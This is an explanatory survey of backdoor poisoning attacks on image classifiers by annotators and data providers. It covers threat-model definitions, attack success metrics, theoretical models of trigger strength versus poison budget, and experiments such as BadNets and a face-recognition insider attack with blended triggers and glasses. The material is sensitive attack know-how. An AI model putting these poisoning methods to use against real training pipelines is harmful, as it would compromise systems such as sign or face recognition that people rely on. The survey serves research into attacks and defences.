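# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers by annotators and data providers

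## What a backdoor is, and what an annotator or a data provider can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit" for a road sign, or "truck" or "deer" for a photograph. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled examples instead of getting them from a programmer. A backdoor is a hidden rule inside such a network. The network performs as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but when a picture contains a certain pattern or feature, called the trigger, the network outputs a class that an attacker chose beforehand, called the target class. Research papers on backdoors in neural networks first appeared in 2017, and the field has grown quickly. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test defences, analysed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025,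 nearly all of them from nine leading conferences.

An attacker can plant a backdoor most easily by training the network, but most people with access to a training set have less control than that. Companies and research groups gather pictures from websites, users and suppliers, and pay strangers to label them. These contributors take no part in the training and usually do not know which network will use the data. An attacker among them may be an annotator, who supplies labels but cannot change any image, or a data provider, who supplies images and may or may not control their labels. If attacks from these positions work, they ought to be more practical than poisoning (corrupting the training data) that depends on knowledge of the victim's network, because they require less of the attacker. Testing this idea requires exact definitions, since the literature uses several important terms in conflicting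 ways.

### The original recipe

A classifier turns an image $x$ into a list of scores $f_\theta(x)$, one per class, and its prediction $F_\theta(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that fix how pixels become scores. The trainer, meaning the person or organisation that trains the network, starts from $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ and looks for the weights that make the average loss small:

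$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the scores move away from the label. Nobody can minimize it exactly for a deep network, so trainers take a small batch of images, compute which change of the weights would lower the loss on that batch, move the weights a little in that direction, and repeat many thousands of times. The procedure has no information about the correct class beyond the labels. It also reinforces any feature that helps predict the label, whether the shape of a truck or a speck in the corner.

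Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, turned this into an attack. They picked some training images at random, stamped a small patch on a copy of each, gave the copies the label of the target class, added them to the training set and trained. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the result as the ordinary training problem with its sum in two parts. If $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the trigger applied and $t$ is the target class, the trainer unknowingly minimises

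$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{\text{altered}} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_j)), t\big)$$

The network lowers the first part by learning the real task. It lowers the second part fastest by learning that the patch means $t$, because the patch is the only feature shared by the altered images that predicts that label. Gu and colleagues suggest that the trained network must contain one network that classifies, a second that detects the patch, and a last layer that lets the second override the first. An attacker cannot add a second network to an architecture that somebody else has fixed, so the experiments tested whether ordinary training could fit both networks into one set of weights.

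Gu and colleagues showed that a network can learn a backdoor and still classify clean images accurately on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner, and they tested it with all 90 pairings of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network. On triggered digits, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. They also trained a network to label every triggered digit as the next one up, and it failed on 0.56% of triggered images. Altered images made up as little as 10% of the training set in these runs, which is a large share by later standards.

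Their second test used 8,612 images of American traffic signs and a trigger the size of a sticky note. With a yellow square, a bomb or a flower as the sticker, the networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A single photograph shows that the attack can work on a real sign, but not how often. They also found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the sticker was present, much as the two-network picture suggests. Some of the backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a retrained network that had never had a backdoor fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

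Gu and colleagues assumed a customer who outsources all of the training to a dishonest contractor, who may change anything, including the final weights. Their recipe alters only the data, but in some of the digit runs they also adjusted the training settings so that training would converge. The original evidence for the recipe therefore comes from people who also ran the training, rather than from a data provider.

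Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, closed much of that gap. They repeated the recipe on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and a standard, unmodified training procedure, and found that altering about 75 of the 50,000 training images was enough for a very effective backdoor. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, and it will serve as the running example. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing (1,000 per class) (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

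### Measuring success

An attacker wants two things at once, and researchers report a number for each. Clean accuracy is the share of $N$ ordinary test images that the model gets right:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : F_\theta(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}$$

Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class. Turner and colleagues define it with a condition that is easy to overlook:

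$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[F_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class. A CIFAR-10 network with no backdoor would otherwise score around 10%, since a tenth of the test images are in the target class and it would classify most of them correctly. With the condition, such a network scores close to zero. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), a network trained on unpoisoned labels classified 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as "deer".

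Clean accuracy matters to the attacker because the trainer checks it. A test set of ordinary images contains no triggers, so a backdoored model can pass it. The trainer also has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. Gu and colleagues suppose that a customer accepts a model if it reaches an expected score, which the customer might take from experience, a simpler model or a contract. With a test like that, the customer would not notice a loss of half a point but would probably notice a loss of eight.

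Both numbers are averages and can hide large differences between classes. In the traffic-sign experiment with the bomb sticker, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, which looks tolerable, but accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A trainer who checked each class separately would have had a fair chance of noticing the larger drop.

### Capability and knowledge

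The threat model is the part of a paper that describes the attacker. It often mixes the attacker's capability, meaning what they can alter, with their knowledge of the network, the training and the data. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, lists capability and knowledge under separate headings in its official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The two vary independently. For example, an annotator might know exactly which network the trainer uses but be unable to alter the images at all.

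Guo and colleagues classify attackers by capability, mainly separating those who run the training from those who control only part of the process. The second group includes several kinds of attacker, one of whom supplies both images and their labels. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) was the first work to design an attack for this contributor, and *SCR* (2026), which proposes a way of detecting altered images, still assumes the same adversary. This attacker can use the stamp-and-relabel method directly. The result is a dirty-label attack, in which the label looks wrong to anyone who checks, such as "deer" on a picture of a truck.

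In a clean-label attack, a data provider changes images but leaves their labels correct. An attacker might do this for either of two reasons, and papers do not always say which applies. In the definition of Guo and colleagues, the attacker has no choice because the trainer does the labelling, so the attacker has to guess how the trainer will label the altered images. Turner and colleagues let the attacker inject any image with any label, so the attacker does not have to guess, but keeps the labels correct so that a human inspector finds nothing odd. *Checkerboard* (2026) is a recent clean-label example in which the trainer collects data from several outside sources and the attacker adds only a faint pattern to a limited number of images.

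A provider who holds pictures from only one class is even more limited. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, give the example of a face-recognition system to which each user submits photographs of their own face. A dishonest user can doctor those photographs freely but cannot change or even see anyone else's. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies a provider with the same restriction.

An annotator, by contrast, can change labels but not images. Jha and colleagues consider crowdsourcing workers who can only mislabel images, which is called a label-only attack. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) place the same limits on the attacker. Some authors call these "clean-image" attacks, a name easily confused with "clean-label", which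 means nearly the opposite.

| Attacker | Images | Labels | Training procedure | Works with this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the training | Alters any | Alters any | Full control, including the final weights | Gu and colleagues |
| Data provider who supplies images with labels | Alters a share | Alters the labels of those images | No control | *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*; *SCR* |
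| Data provider who supplies images only | Alters a share | Leaves them correct, by necessity or by choice | No control | Turner and colleagues; *Checkerboard* |
| Data provider with one class only | Alters some images of the target class | Leaves them correct | No control | Zeng and colleagues; *Wicked Oddities* |
| Annotator | Alters none | Alters a share | No control | Jha and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |

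The table does not rank attackers from strongest to weakest. An annotator may see the entire dataset and can choose which labels to change from all of it, which the owner of one set of face photographs cannot do. But that owner can put a pattern into the training images that nobody else has seen. Every attacker also needs someone to show the finished model an image containing the trigger, because the backdoor has no effect otherwise. The table omits this requirement because all the attackers share it.

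Attackers' knowledge varies just as much. The attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* does not know the network's architecture (its design), its weights or the rest of the training set. Turner and colleagues generally assume full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure, arguing that most trainers use the same few standard designs. They also test a weaker attacker who has to work from a different architecture and a different dataset. Zeng and colleagues assume an attacker somewhere in between, who has sample images of the target class and knows that the trainer is building, say, a face recogniser, but does not know whose faces it will have to tell apart. This attacker may collect unrelated faces from the internet to practise on. An attacker might also know the trainer's defence. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* includes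 a test in which the annotator has the defender's scoring code.

### Four meanings of "black-box"

The terms "white-box" and "black-box", the usual shorthand for an attacker who knows a lot or a little, work badly here. For example, neither clearly describes an attacker who supplies a few hundred pictures to a CIFAR-10 trainer and knows the ten classes but not which network the trainer will use.

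*Diversity Matters* (2026) would call this attacker black-box. It uses the term for an attacker who does not know the victim's architecture, parameters or training procedure, even though that attacker has the complete clean training set and can relabel images in it. Many poisoning papers use the term in the same way.

Abad and colleagues would call an attack by an annotator or a data provider "gray-box". They use "white-box" for full access to the model, the training process and the data, "black-box" for the least access, and "gray-box" for everything in between. One of their gray-box examples is an attacker who can inject malicious samples into part of the training data but controls neither the model nor the training. The line between gray-box and black-box is blurry, because one of their black-box attackers also gets malicious samples into part of the training data, by putting stickers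 on real stop signs in the hope that a camera will collect them for training.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, would also say "gray-box", but for a different reason. All their attackers can add altered images and do nothing more, so they classify attackers by knowledge. The white-box attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution. The gray-box attacker knows the task and the kind of data but not the exact architecture. The black-box attacker lacks direct knowledge of the task, the model and the data, and must use public substitutes. The paper uses "black-box" slightly differently when describing its experimental setup, where the term refers to a deliberate mismatch of architectures. Under the scheme of Abad and colleagues, all three attackers would be gray-box, because none of them controls the training.

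*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as someone who can only send inputs to a finished model and read its outputs. Such an attacker cannot poison anything and has to exploit a bias that the model already has. An annotator or data provider who plants a backdoor would not be black-box under this definition.

So a claim that a backdoor attack "works in the black-box setting" is hard to interpret without knowing how the paper defines that setting. From here on, a black-box attacker is one who does not know the victim model's architecture, weights or training settings. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and training procedure, or has the trained model itself. Neither term describes the attacker's capabilities. By these definitions, the main experiments of Turner and colleagues and of Jha and colleagues are white-box, though Jha and colleagues then repeat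 their attack with wrong assumptions about the victim's architecture and training settings.

This usage of "black-box" doesn't cover what the attacker knows about the training data. A black-box attacker who has the whole training set is in a much better position than one who has only their own photographs. Zeng and colleagues' main criticism of earlier clean-label attacks is that they needed images from every class. Jha and colleagues found that their own attack was more sensitive to missing training images than to a wrong guess about the architecture. For some attacks, then, knowledge of the data matters more than knowledge of the model, so each description of a black-box attack should also state what the attacker knew about the data.

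### From percentages to images

Poison rate, the share of the training data that the attacker alters, is the usual measure of what an attack costs. The trouble is that the share can be of different things. Guo and colleagues define two versions, one for the whole training set and one for a single class:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{altered images}}{\text{all training images}}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{\text{altered images in class } k}{\text{all training images in class } k}$$

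If a dataset has ten equal classes and an attack alters only one of them, $\alpha$ is a tenth of $\beta_k$. Altering 5% of one CIFAR-10 class changes 250 images, or 0.5% of the set. Altering 2% of the whole set changes 1,000 images, four times as many, even though the percentage is lower. Xu and colleagues use a third base, the images outside the target class, of which CIFAR-10 has 45,000.

| Rate as stated | Share of what | Images in CIFAR-10 | Share of the whole set | Work |
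|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Whole set | 5 | 0.01% | Feng and colleagues |
| 0.05% | Whole set | 25 | 0.05% | Zeng and colleagues |
| 0.15% | Whole set | 75 | 0.15% | Turner and colleagues, repeating the 2017 recipe |
| 0.5% | Non-target images | 225 | 0.45% | Xu and colleagues |
| 6% | One class | 300 | 0.6% | Turner and colleagues, clean-label |
| 2% | Whole set | 1,000 | 2% | Jha and colleagues |
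| 3% | Whole set | 1,500 | 3% | *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* |

Zeng and colleagues give their rate as both 0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 are the same 25 images. Some attackers add images instead of replacing them, which increases the denominator. The difference is negligible for 25 images in 50,000 but becomes noticeable at the 10% used in the early digit experiments.

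Even when counted correctly, the number of poisoned images an attack needs varies with the setup. Feng and colleagues list 7% as the lowest rate at which the BadNets recipe passes 90% success, which on CIFAR-10 would be 3,500 images. Turner and colleagues needed about 75. The gap probably comes from differences in the trigger and the training. For instance, trainers often crop and flip their images at random. In one of Turner and colleagues' clean-label tests, this made a trigger in a single corner almost useless, while a trigger repeated in all four corners worked better than it had without the cropping and flipping. Comparisons are safest between attacks that the same people ran in the same setup.

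CIFAR-10 is also a narrow basis for judging defences. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K, a far harder dataset. Results on 32-pixel images are easy to compare with one another, but they may not carry over to photographs of ordinary size.

Success rates can be hard to compare because they may be measured on different images. Some attacks try to make the classifier assign any image with the trigger to the target class. Others try this only with images from one source class, such as trucks, and researchers then measure success on that class alone. Jha and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 with the same trigger, a faint pattern of stripes. With 150 changed labels, the one-class attack succeeded on 12.4% of trucks and the all-class attack on 17.2% of images. With 500 changed labels, the rates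 were 87.2% and 58.1%, and with 1,000 they were 99.4% and 88.9%. The attacker also changed different labels in the two versions, so the gaps reflect differences in both the attack and the test.

The headline 99.4% therefore applies only to trucks. Xu and colleagues report 97.9% on a harder task, which covers all nine non-target classes of CIFAR-10, with 225 changed labels instead of 1,000 and a trigger they chose themselves.

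## Theory: why a few altered examples are enough without knowing the model

Training reinforces whatever predicts the label, so a network often relies on something other than the whole object. Networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images learn to associate antlers with the class "deer", and adding antlers to a picture from another class makes them more likely to classify it as a deer. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) takes this example from earlier work and adds another, a tennis ball that makes an ImageNet classifier more likely to predict "tennis ball". Researchers call this shortcut learning. A trigger is a shortcut that somebody has put into the data on purpose. If that is right, the attacker has to know what is easy to learn from the data, but the victim's architecture matters much less, because most networks would learn the same shortcut. Several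 groups have proved theorems about parts of this idea, mostly for models far simpler than a real network.

### The trigger as a strong feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears" or "has a red square in the corner". They measure its strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the trained network. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin by which networks prefer the training label of an image with the feature, when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature were in the training set. The strength is then

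$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A picture of a rare dog breed has high strength, because a few examples greatly improve the network's accuracy on that breed. One more picture with some grass in it has almost no strength.

The central assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed gap, than every other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples. The argument for this is that without altered examples, nothing in training teaches the network to put triggered images in the target class. With all of them, the network does so reliably, so its output must rise steeply at some point as altered examples are added. If some other feature were stronger, it would have made a better trigger.

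Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption with eight attacks on CIFAR-10. For each attack, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data. In seven of the eight, estimated strength separated altered images from clean ones almost perfectly (0.97 or more on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The exception, at 0.61, was a dirty-label attack with 2,500 altered images. In a random half of that dataset, adding more altered images made no difference to the network's output. When the networks were trained on 30% of the data instead, the score rose to 0.99. The around 1,250 altered images in a random half were probably already enough for the network to learn the trigger fully, which fits the idea that a strong shortcut needs few examples.

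The definition assumes a fixed training procedure, though, so strength is not a property of the data alone. Because all these experiments used one architecture, they do not show that a trigger that is strong for one network is strong for another.

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue more broadly that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other images then made the network more likely to classify them as cats. A natural dataset could also contain many cats in hats, though that would be odd. The examples don't prove the claim, but it is hard to see what general test would separate an attacker's hats from naturally occurring ones.

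### Room for a second rule

A network can learn the shortcut only if it has capacity to spare while learning the real task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalises this for problems with two classes. It considers a family of classifiers, one of which labels every ordinary input correctly. The family's memorisation capacity is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of out-of-the-ordinary inputs such that, however labels are assigned to the sets, some classifier in the family produces those labels and still labels ordinary inputs correctly.

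Their main result is that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets of inputs that the allowed triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. When a backdoor is possible, the attacker needs a number of altered examples of the order of

$$m \approx \frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

$\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs the attacker can tolerate failing on, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and VC is a standard measure of how flexible the family is. The formula does not include the size of the clean training set, so the number of altered examples that is enough for a small dataset is also enough for a huge one, even though their share of the data approaches zero as the dataset grows.

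A linear classifier has spare capacity for a backdoor when real images don't vary in every possible direction. Suppose images have $d$ pixel values, but real images vary along only $s$ independent directions, perhaps because some pixels are always black. The spare capacity is then at least $d - s$. Manoj and Blum prove that if $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, a trigger pointing in a random direction works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't have to know which directions real images leave unused. If ordinary inputs fill the whole space, a linear classifier has no spare capacity and the attack fails.

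The proof assumes that the trainer finds the classifier with the fewest training errors and that the attacker puts false labels on all the altered examples. It also greatly overestimates how many altered examples the attacker needs. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values has a VC dimension of 3,073, so 90% success would take about 30,000 altered images, ignoring a constant that the formula leaves out. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 with a far more flexible network. The theorem explains why the number need not grow with the dataset, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of that number.

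Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single altered example can be enough to backdoor a linear model or a basic kind of neural network, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The attacker does know the architecture, the learning algorithm and the size of the training set, so this is a white-box result by the definitions used here. The guarantee also requires a very strong example. For a linear classifier, the length of the added vector must grow roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples, but pixel values have a maximum. The required length stops growing if the attacker knows a direction that the data do not use. In experiments, including some on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Peinemann and colleagues reached 100% success with much weaker examples than the guarantee requires.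 They did not study whether anyone would notice these examples.

### The budget curve

An attacker who alters fewer examples thus seems to need a stronger trigger. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how much stronger the trigger must be as the number of altered examples falls. Their work was prompted by a finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training text grows.

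They replace images with points in space. The source class is a cloud of points around a centre $\mu$ and the target class is a cloud of the same shape around $-\mu$, both with normally distributed (Gaussian) noise. The attacker picks a share $\pi$ of the source class, moves those points a distance $\alpha$ in a trigger direction $v$, and changes their labels. In the previous section $\alpha$ was a share of the data, but here it is the strength of the trigger. The training set then has three parts:

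| Group | Share of the training set | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean source | $(1-\pi)/2$ | $\mu$ | Source ($+1$) |
| Clean target | $1/2$ | $-\mu$ | Target ($-1$) |
| Altered | $\pi/2$ | $\mu + \alpha v$ | Target ($-1$) |

The classifier is a single artificial neuron with a linear part and a squared part:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c$$

A positive output means "source" and a negative one means "target". The squared term depends on how far a point lies along the direction $u$, and $\beta$ sets the term's weight. Training picks the $w$, $\beta$ and $c$ that minimize the squared error between the outputs and the labels. The budget curve gives the smallest $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen attack success rate for each value of $\pi$.

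Take the linear part alone ($\beta = 0$), which stands for a network whose internal features stay fixed during training. The altered points pull the weights towards treating direction $v$ as a sign of the target class. The pull is proportional to how many altered points there are and how far they have moved, so to $\pi\alpha$. At test time the attacker moves a point by $\alpha$ again, and its output changes by the weight times the distance, or $\pi\alpha \times \alpha = \pi\alpha^2$. Keeping that product constant as $\pi$ shrinks requires

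$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}$$

Now add the squared part, with $u$ pointing at the trigger. This stands for a network that learns its features from the data. On clean data $\beta$ is exactly zero, because the squared feature is no help in telling the classes apart. The altered points make it useful, and for small $\pi$ training sets $\beta$ roughly in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. A triggered test point has a squared feature of about $\alpha^2$, so the output moves by $\pi\alpha^2 \times \alpha^2 = \pi\alpha^4$, and

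$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

With 100 times fewer altered images, the fixed-feature model therefore needs a trigger $100^{1/2} = 10$ times as strong, while the feature-learning model needs one only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times as strong. For a classifier with 93% clean accuracy and a target of 90% attack success, the formulas of Seddik and Seddik for small $\pi$ give these strengths, in units of the noise along the trigger direction:

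| Share of the source class altered | Fixed features | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79 | 10.6 |
| 0.001% | 793 | 33.5 |

In this model, the backdoor needs only a few altered examples because the network can learn features, the same ability that makes neural networks perform well. Feature learning does not raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach, which for this classifier is about 98% with or without it.

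The attack also barely changes average clean accuracy. The altered points shift the boundary between the classes slightly, so the network gets a few more source images wrong and a few more target images right. Because the two clouds have the same size and shape, the loss and the gain cancel to first order, leaving a change in average accuracy of order $\pi^2$. Seddik and Seddik conclude that a defender has no first-order signal to find, but this holds only for average accuracy. If the attacker alters 1% of the source class in the example above, accuracy falls by about 0.28 percentage points on that class and rises by the same amount on the other. A class-by-class check on a large enough test set would reveal these changes.

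The law matches the language-model finding less well than Seddik and Seddik suggest. If the number of altered examples stays constant while the dataset grows 100-fold, $\pi$ falls 100-fold and the trigger has to become 3.2 times as strong. Manoj and Blum predict that a constant number is enough with an unchanged trigger. The difference is probably due to the learner. Manoj and Blum's learner fits every training example, however rare, while a single neuron's fit is a compromise between groups that gives a rare group little weight. Large networks often fit nearly all their training data, so in this respect they may be closer to Manoj and Blum's learner.

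### Checks on image data

To test the formulas, Seddik and Seddik took one pair of classes from each of three image datasets: 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. The fitted exponents came out close to $-1/2$ and $-1/4$, as predicted. Their results with 1% of the source class altered and a trigger of strength 1 were:

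| Dataset | Attack success, learned features | Attack success, fixed features | Clean accuracy, learned features | Clean accuracy, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% | 15% | 97% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 95% | 7% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53% | 33% | 71% | 66% |

These checks are less independent than they look. According to the protocol, Seddik and Seddik trained the neuron on artificial Gaussian points drawn to match the measured average and spread of each class, not on the pictures themselves. The theory implies that both versions of the neuron should have the same clean accuracy, but on MNIST they differ by 12 points. Something other than the trigger mechanism causes this difference, and it may account for part of the gap in attack success. The tests also go no lower than 1% of the source class, or 0.5% of the whole set, which is more than three times the share that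 Turner and colleagues needed for the ordinary recipe.

There is some evidence that the result extends beyond one neuron. Seddik and Seddik trained a neural network with its features either nearly fixed or free to change, and it needed a weaker trigger when they could change, at every share of altered examples tried. This supports the direction of the effect, but not the exact exponent. They also learned $u$ during training instead of assuming that it points straight at the trigger. As the trigger grew stronger, the alignment of $u$ with it fell from 0.95 to 0.64 of the maximum, but attack success stayed within 3 percentage points of the best possible. Partial alignment is enough because the law that allows a weaker trigger applies once alignment exceeds about $\pi^{1/4}$, which is 0.1 when $\pi$ is 0.01%.

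### Direction and strength

The trigger's direction matters as much as its length. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proved that for Gaussian data the best direction is the one along which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all along some direction, a trigger of any size works there, given enough data. Image datasets tend to have many directions along which they barely vary, which would explain why triggers that people cannot see succeed. The guarantee needs a fixed share of altered data, and the paper left open what happens as that share goes to zero. Its bound on the error for triggered images contains the network's overall error divided by the share of altered data. When that share is 0.15%, the overall error is multiplied by 667, so the bound guarantees very little.

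The formula of Seddik and Seddik also requires the least trigger strength in the direction where the data vary least. They state the reverse in their commentary, apparently by mistake, and in their experiments they place the trigger along the direction of greatest variation. Their formula requires the strongest trigger in that direction, so a weaker trigger could have worked in a different one.

They also assume that the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, which an attacker who puts a sticker on a real road sign can't count on. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fixed the strength at test time and varied it in training. In their theory, which covers linear classifiers on data with about as many dimensions as examples, the attack improves up to a certain training strength and then gets worse. When the training trigger is very strong,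 the classifier can fit the altered examples with a tiny weight on the trigger, so it hardly reacts to a weaker trigger later. They found the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, a standard deep network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data altered. Triggers in directions where the data varies little worked best there too. These experiments are better evidence about real networks than the fitted Gaussian data, although two classes with 5% of the data altered is still an easy setting for an attacker.

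### When the labels are correct, or the images untouched

All these models of $\alpha$ and $\pi$ let the attacker change an image and its label together. In a clean-label attack, the altered points come from the target class and keep their labels, so their centre is $-\mu + \alpha v$. Seddik and Seddik do not treat this case, but the linear version of their model shows why it is harder. With 93% clean accuracy, the average output is $+0.69$ for a source image and $-0.69$ for a target image. To reach the target label of $-1$, the trigger would have to lower the output by 1.69 for a relabelled source image, but by only 0.31 for a correctly labelled target image. Even a trigger that lowers the output by the full 0.31 moves a source image only from $0.69$ to $0.38$, which is still on the source side. When noise is included, the attack succeeds on at most about 20% of source images when $\pi$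 is small, however strong the trigger.

*Checkerboard* describes the same obstacle for real networks: a clean-label trigger has to compete with the genuine features of the target class. Khaddaj and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. With 5% of the data altered, two dirty-label attacks cut accuracy on triggered images to 13% and 11% (10% would mean complete success). A clean-label attack cut it only to 72%, or to 42% when the attacker also distorted the images to make their real features less useful. Even so, the attacker does not need to learn about the victim's network. The trigger in *Checkerboard* comes from a formula that uses neither training data nor a surrogate model (a stand-in network that the attacker trains), and it outperformed earlier clean-label triggers with a similar limit on visibility.

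*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error on clean and triggered images under clean-label attacks in terms of the error on the poisoned training set. The bounds hold for any training algorithm, which suits a black-box attacker. But they assume the network already fits the poisoned data, so they do not explain why it would learn the trigger during training when the real features already predict the label.

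These models fit annotators even less well, because annotators don't alter images, so there is no shifted cloud of points and no $\alpha$ to choose. Setting $\alpha = 0$ in the formula of Seddik and Seddik amounts to relabelling source images at random. If an annotator did this to 1% of the class in the running example, the share of source images classified as the target would go from 6.7% to about 7.0%, too small a change to be a backdoor. An annotator has to pick images that already differ from the rest in some consistent way. Accordingly, the bound that Xu and colleagues prove for label-only attacks depends on how closely triggered images resemble the relabelled ones.

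The excess capacity described by Manoj and Blum lies outside the range of ordinary images, so an annotator, who can only relabel ordinary images, cannot use it. If the annotator relabels trucks photographed at dusk, a network that learns the rule will also misclassify ordinary test images of trucks at dusk. Using a common feature as the trigger therefore lowers clean accuracy, while a rare feature leaves the annotator few labels to change. The shortcut idea still applies to features such as antlers, which were in the data before any attack. It explains less about the striped trigger of Jha and colleagues, which appears in none of the training images, and the models above do not explain why changing labels should teach a network to respond to it.

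## Experiments with contributors who supply both images and labels

A contributor who controls both images and labels can add a pattern that nobody else has seen and attach a label that the image's real content does not predict. This avoids the difficulties that more restricted attackers face, so such a contributor should be the most likely to succeed at poisoning without knowledge of the model.

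### An attacker who sees neither the model nor the data

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* considers an insider on the team that collects pictures for a face-recognition system. The insider wants the system to mistake them for a particular colleague, perhaps to get through a locked door. They know nothing about the network or the other pictures, and can slip in only a few of their own.

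To simulate this, the researchers split about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people into separate sets for training, for making altered images and for testing. The attacker therefore altered pictures from outside the training set, but these came from the same collection and were prepared in the same way, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The researchers trained the victim model, a nine-layer network called DeepID, from scratch. Without any poisoning, its accuracy on clean test images was 97.83%.

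The simplest attack used five slightly noisy copies of one person's photograph, labelled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave the wrong name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. This test was easy because the noise was almost invisible and the network only had to memorise one picture.

A trigger that works on any face is harder to plant. One method blends a pattern $k$ into a face $x$:

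$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

As in the previous section, $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger, but here it runs from 0 (no pattern) to 1 (nothing but the pattern). The attacker can use a faint pattern in training, where somebody might look at the images, and a stronger one at test time. With 115 altered images and a pattern of random dots at $\alpha = 0.2$ in training, the attack succeeded on 97% of test images at $\alpha = 0.5$, 54% at $0.2$ and 2% at $0.1$. The 97% success rate therefore requires a test image that is half dots, which an attacker could submit by uploading a file but not by standing in front of a camera.

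The same results show the effect that Flynn and colleagues later studied, where training with a stronger trigger makes a weak one less effective at test time. When the dots were at $\alpha = 0.1$ at test time, raising their strength in training from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the success rate at all four poison counts. With 577 altered images, the rate fell from 28% to 7%.

For attacks through a camera, the researchers pasted pictures of glasses onto faces. Another version used faint glasses in training and solid ones at test time. With 57 of these training images, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time for purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed reading glasses. The black frames needed about ten times as many images as the sunglasses, possibly because they cover less of the area around the eyes. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5% and 98%.

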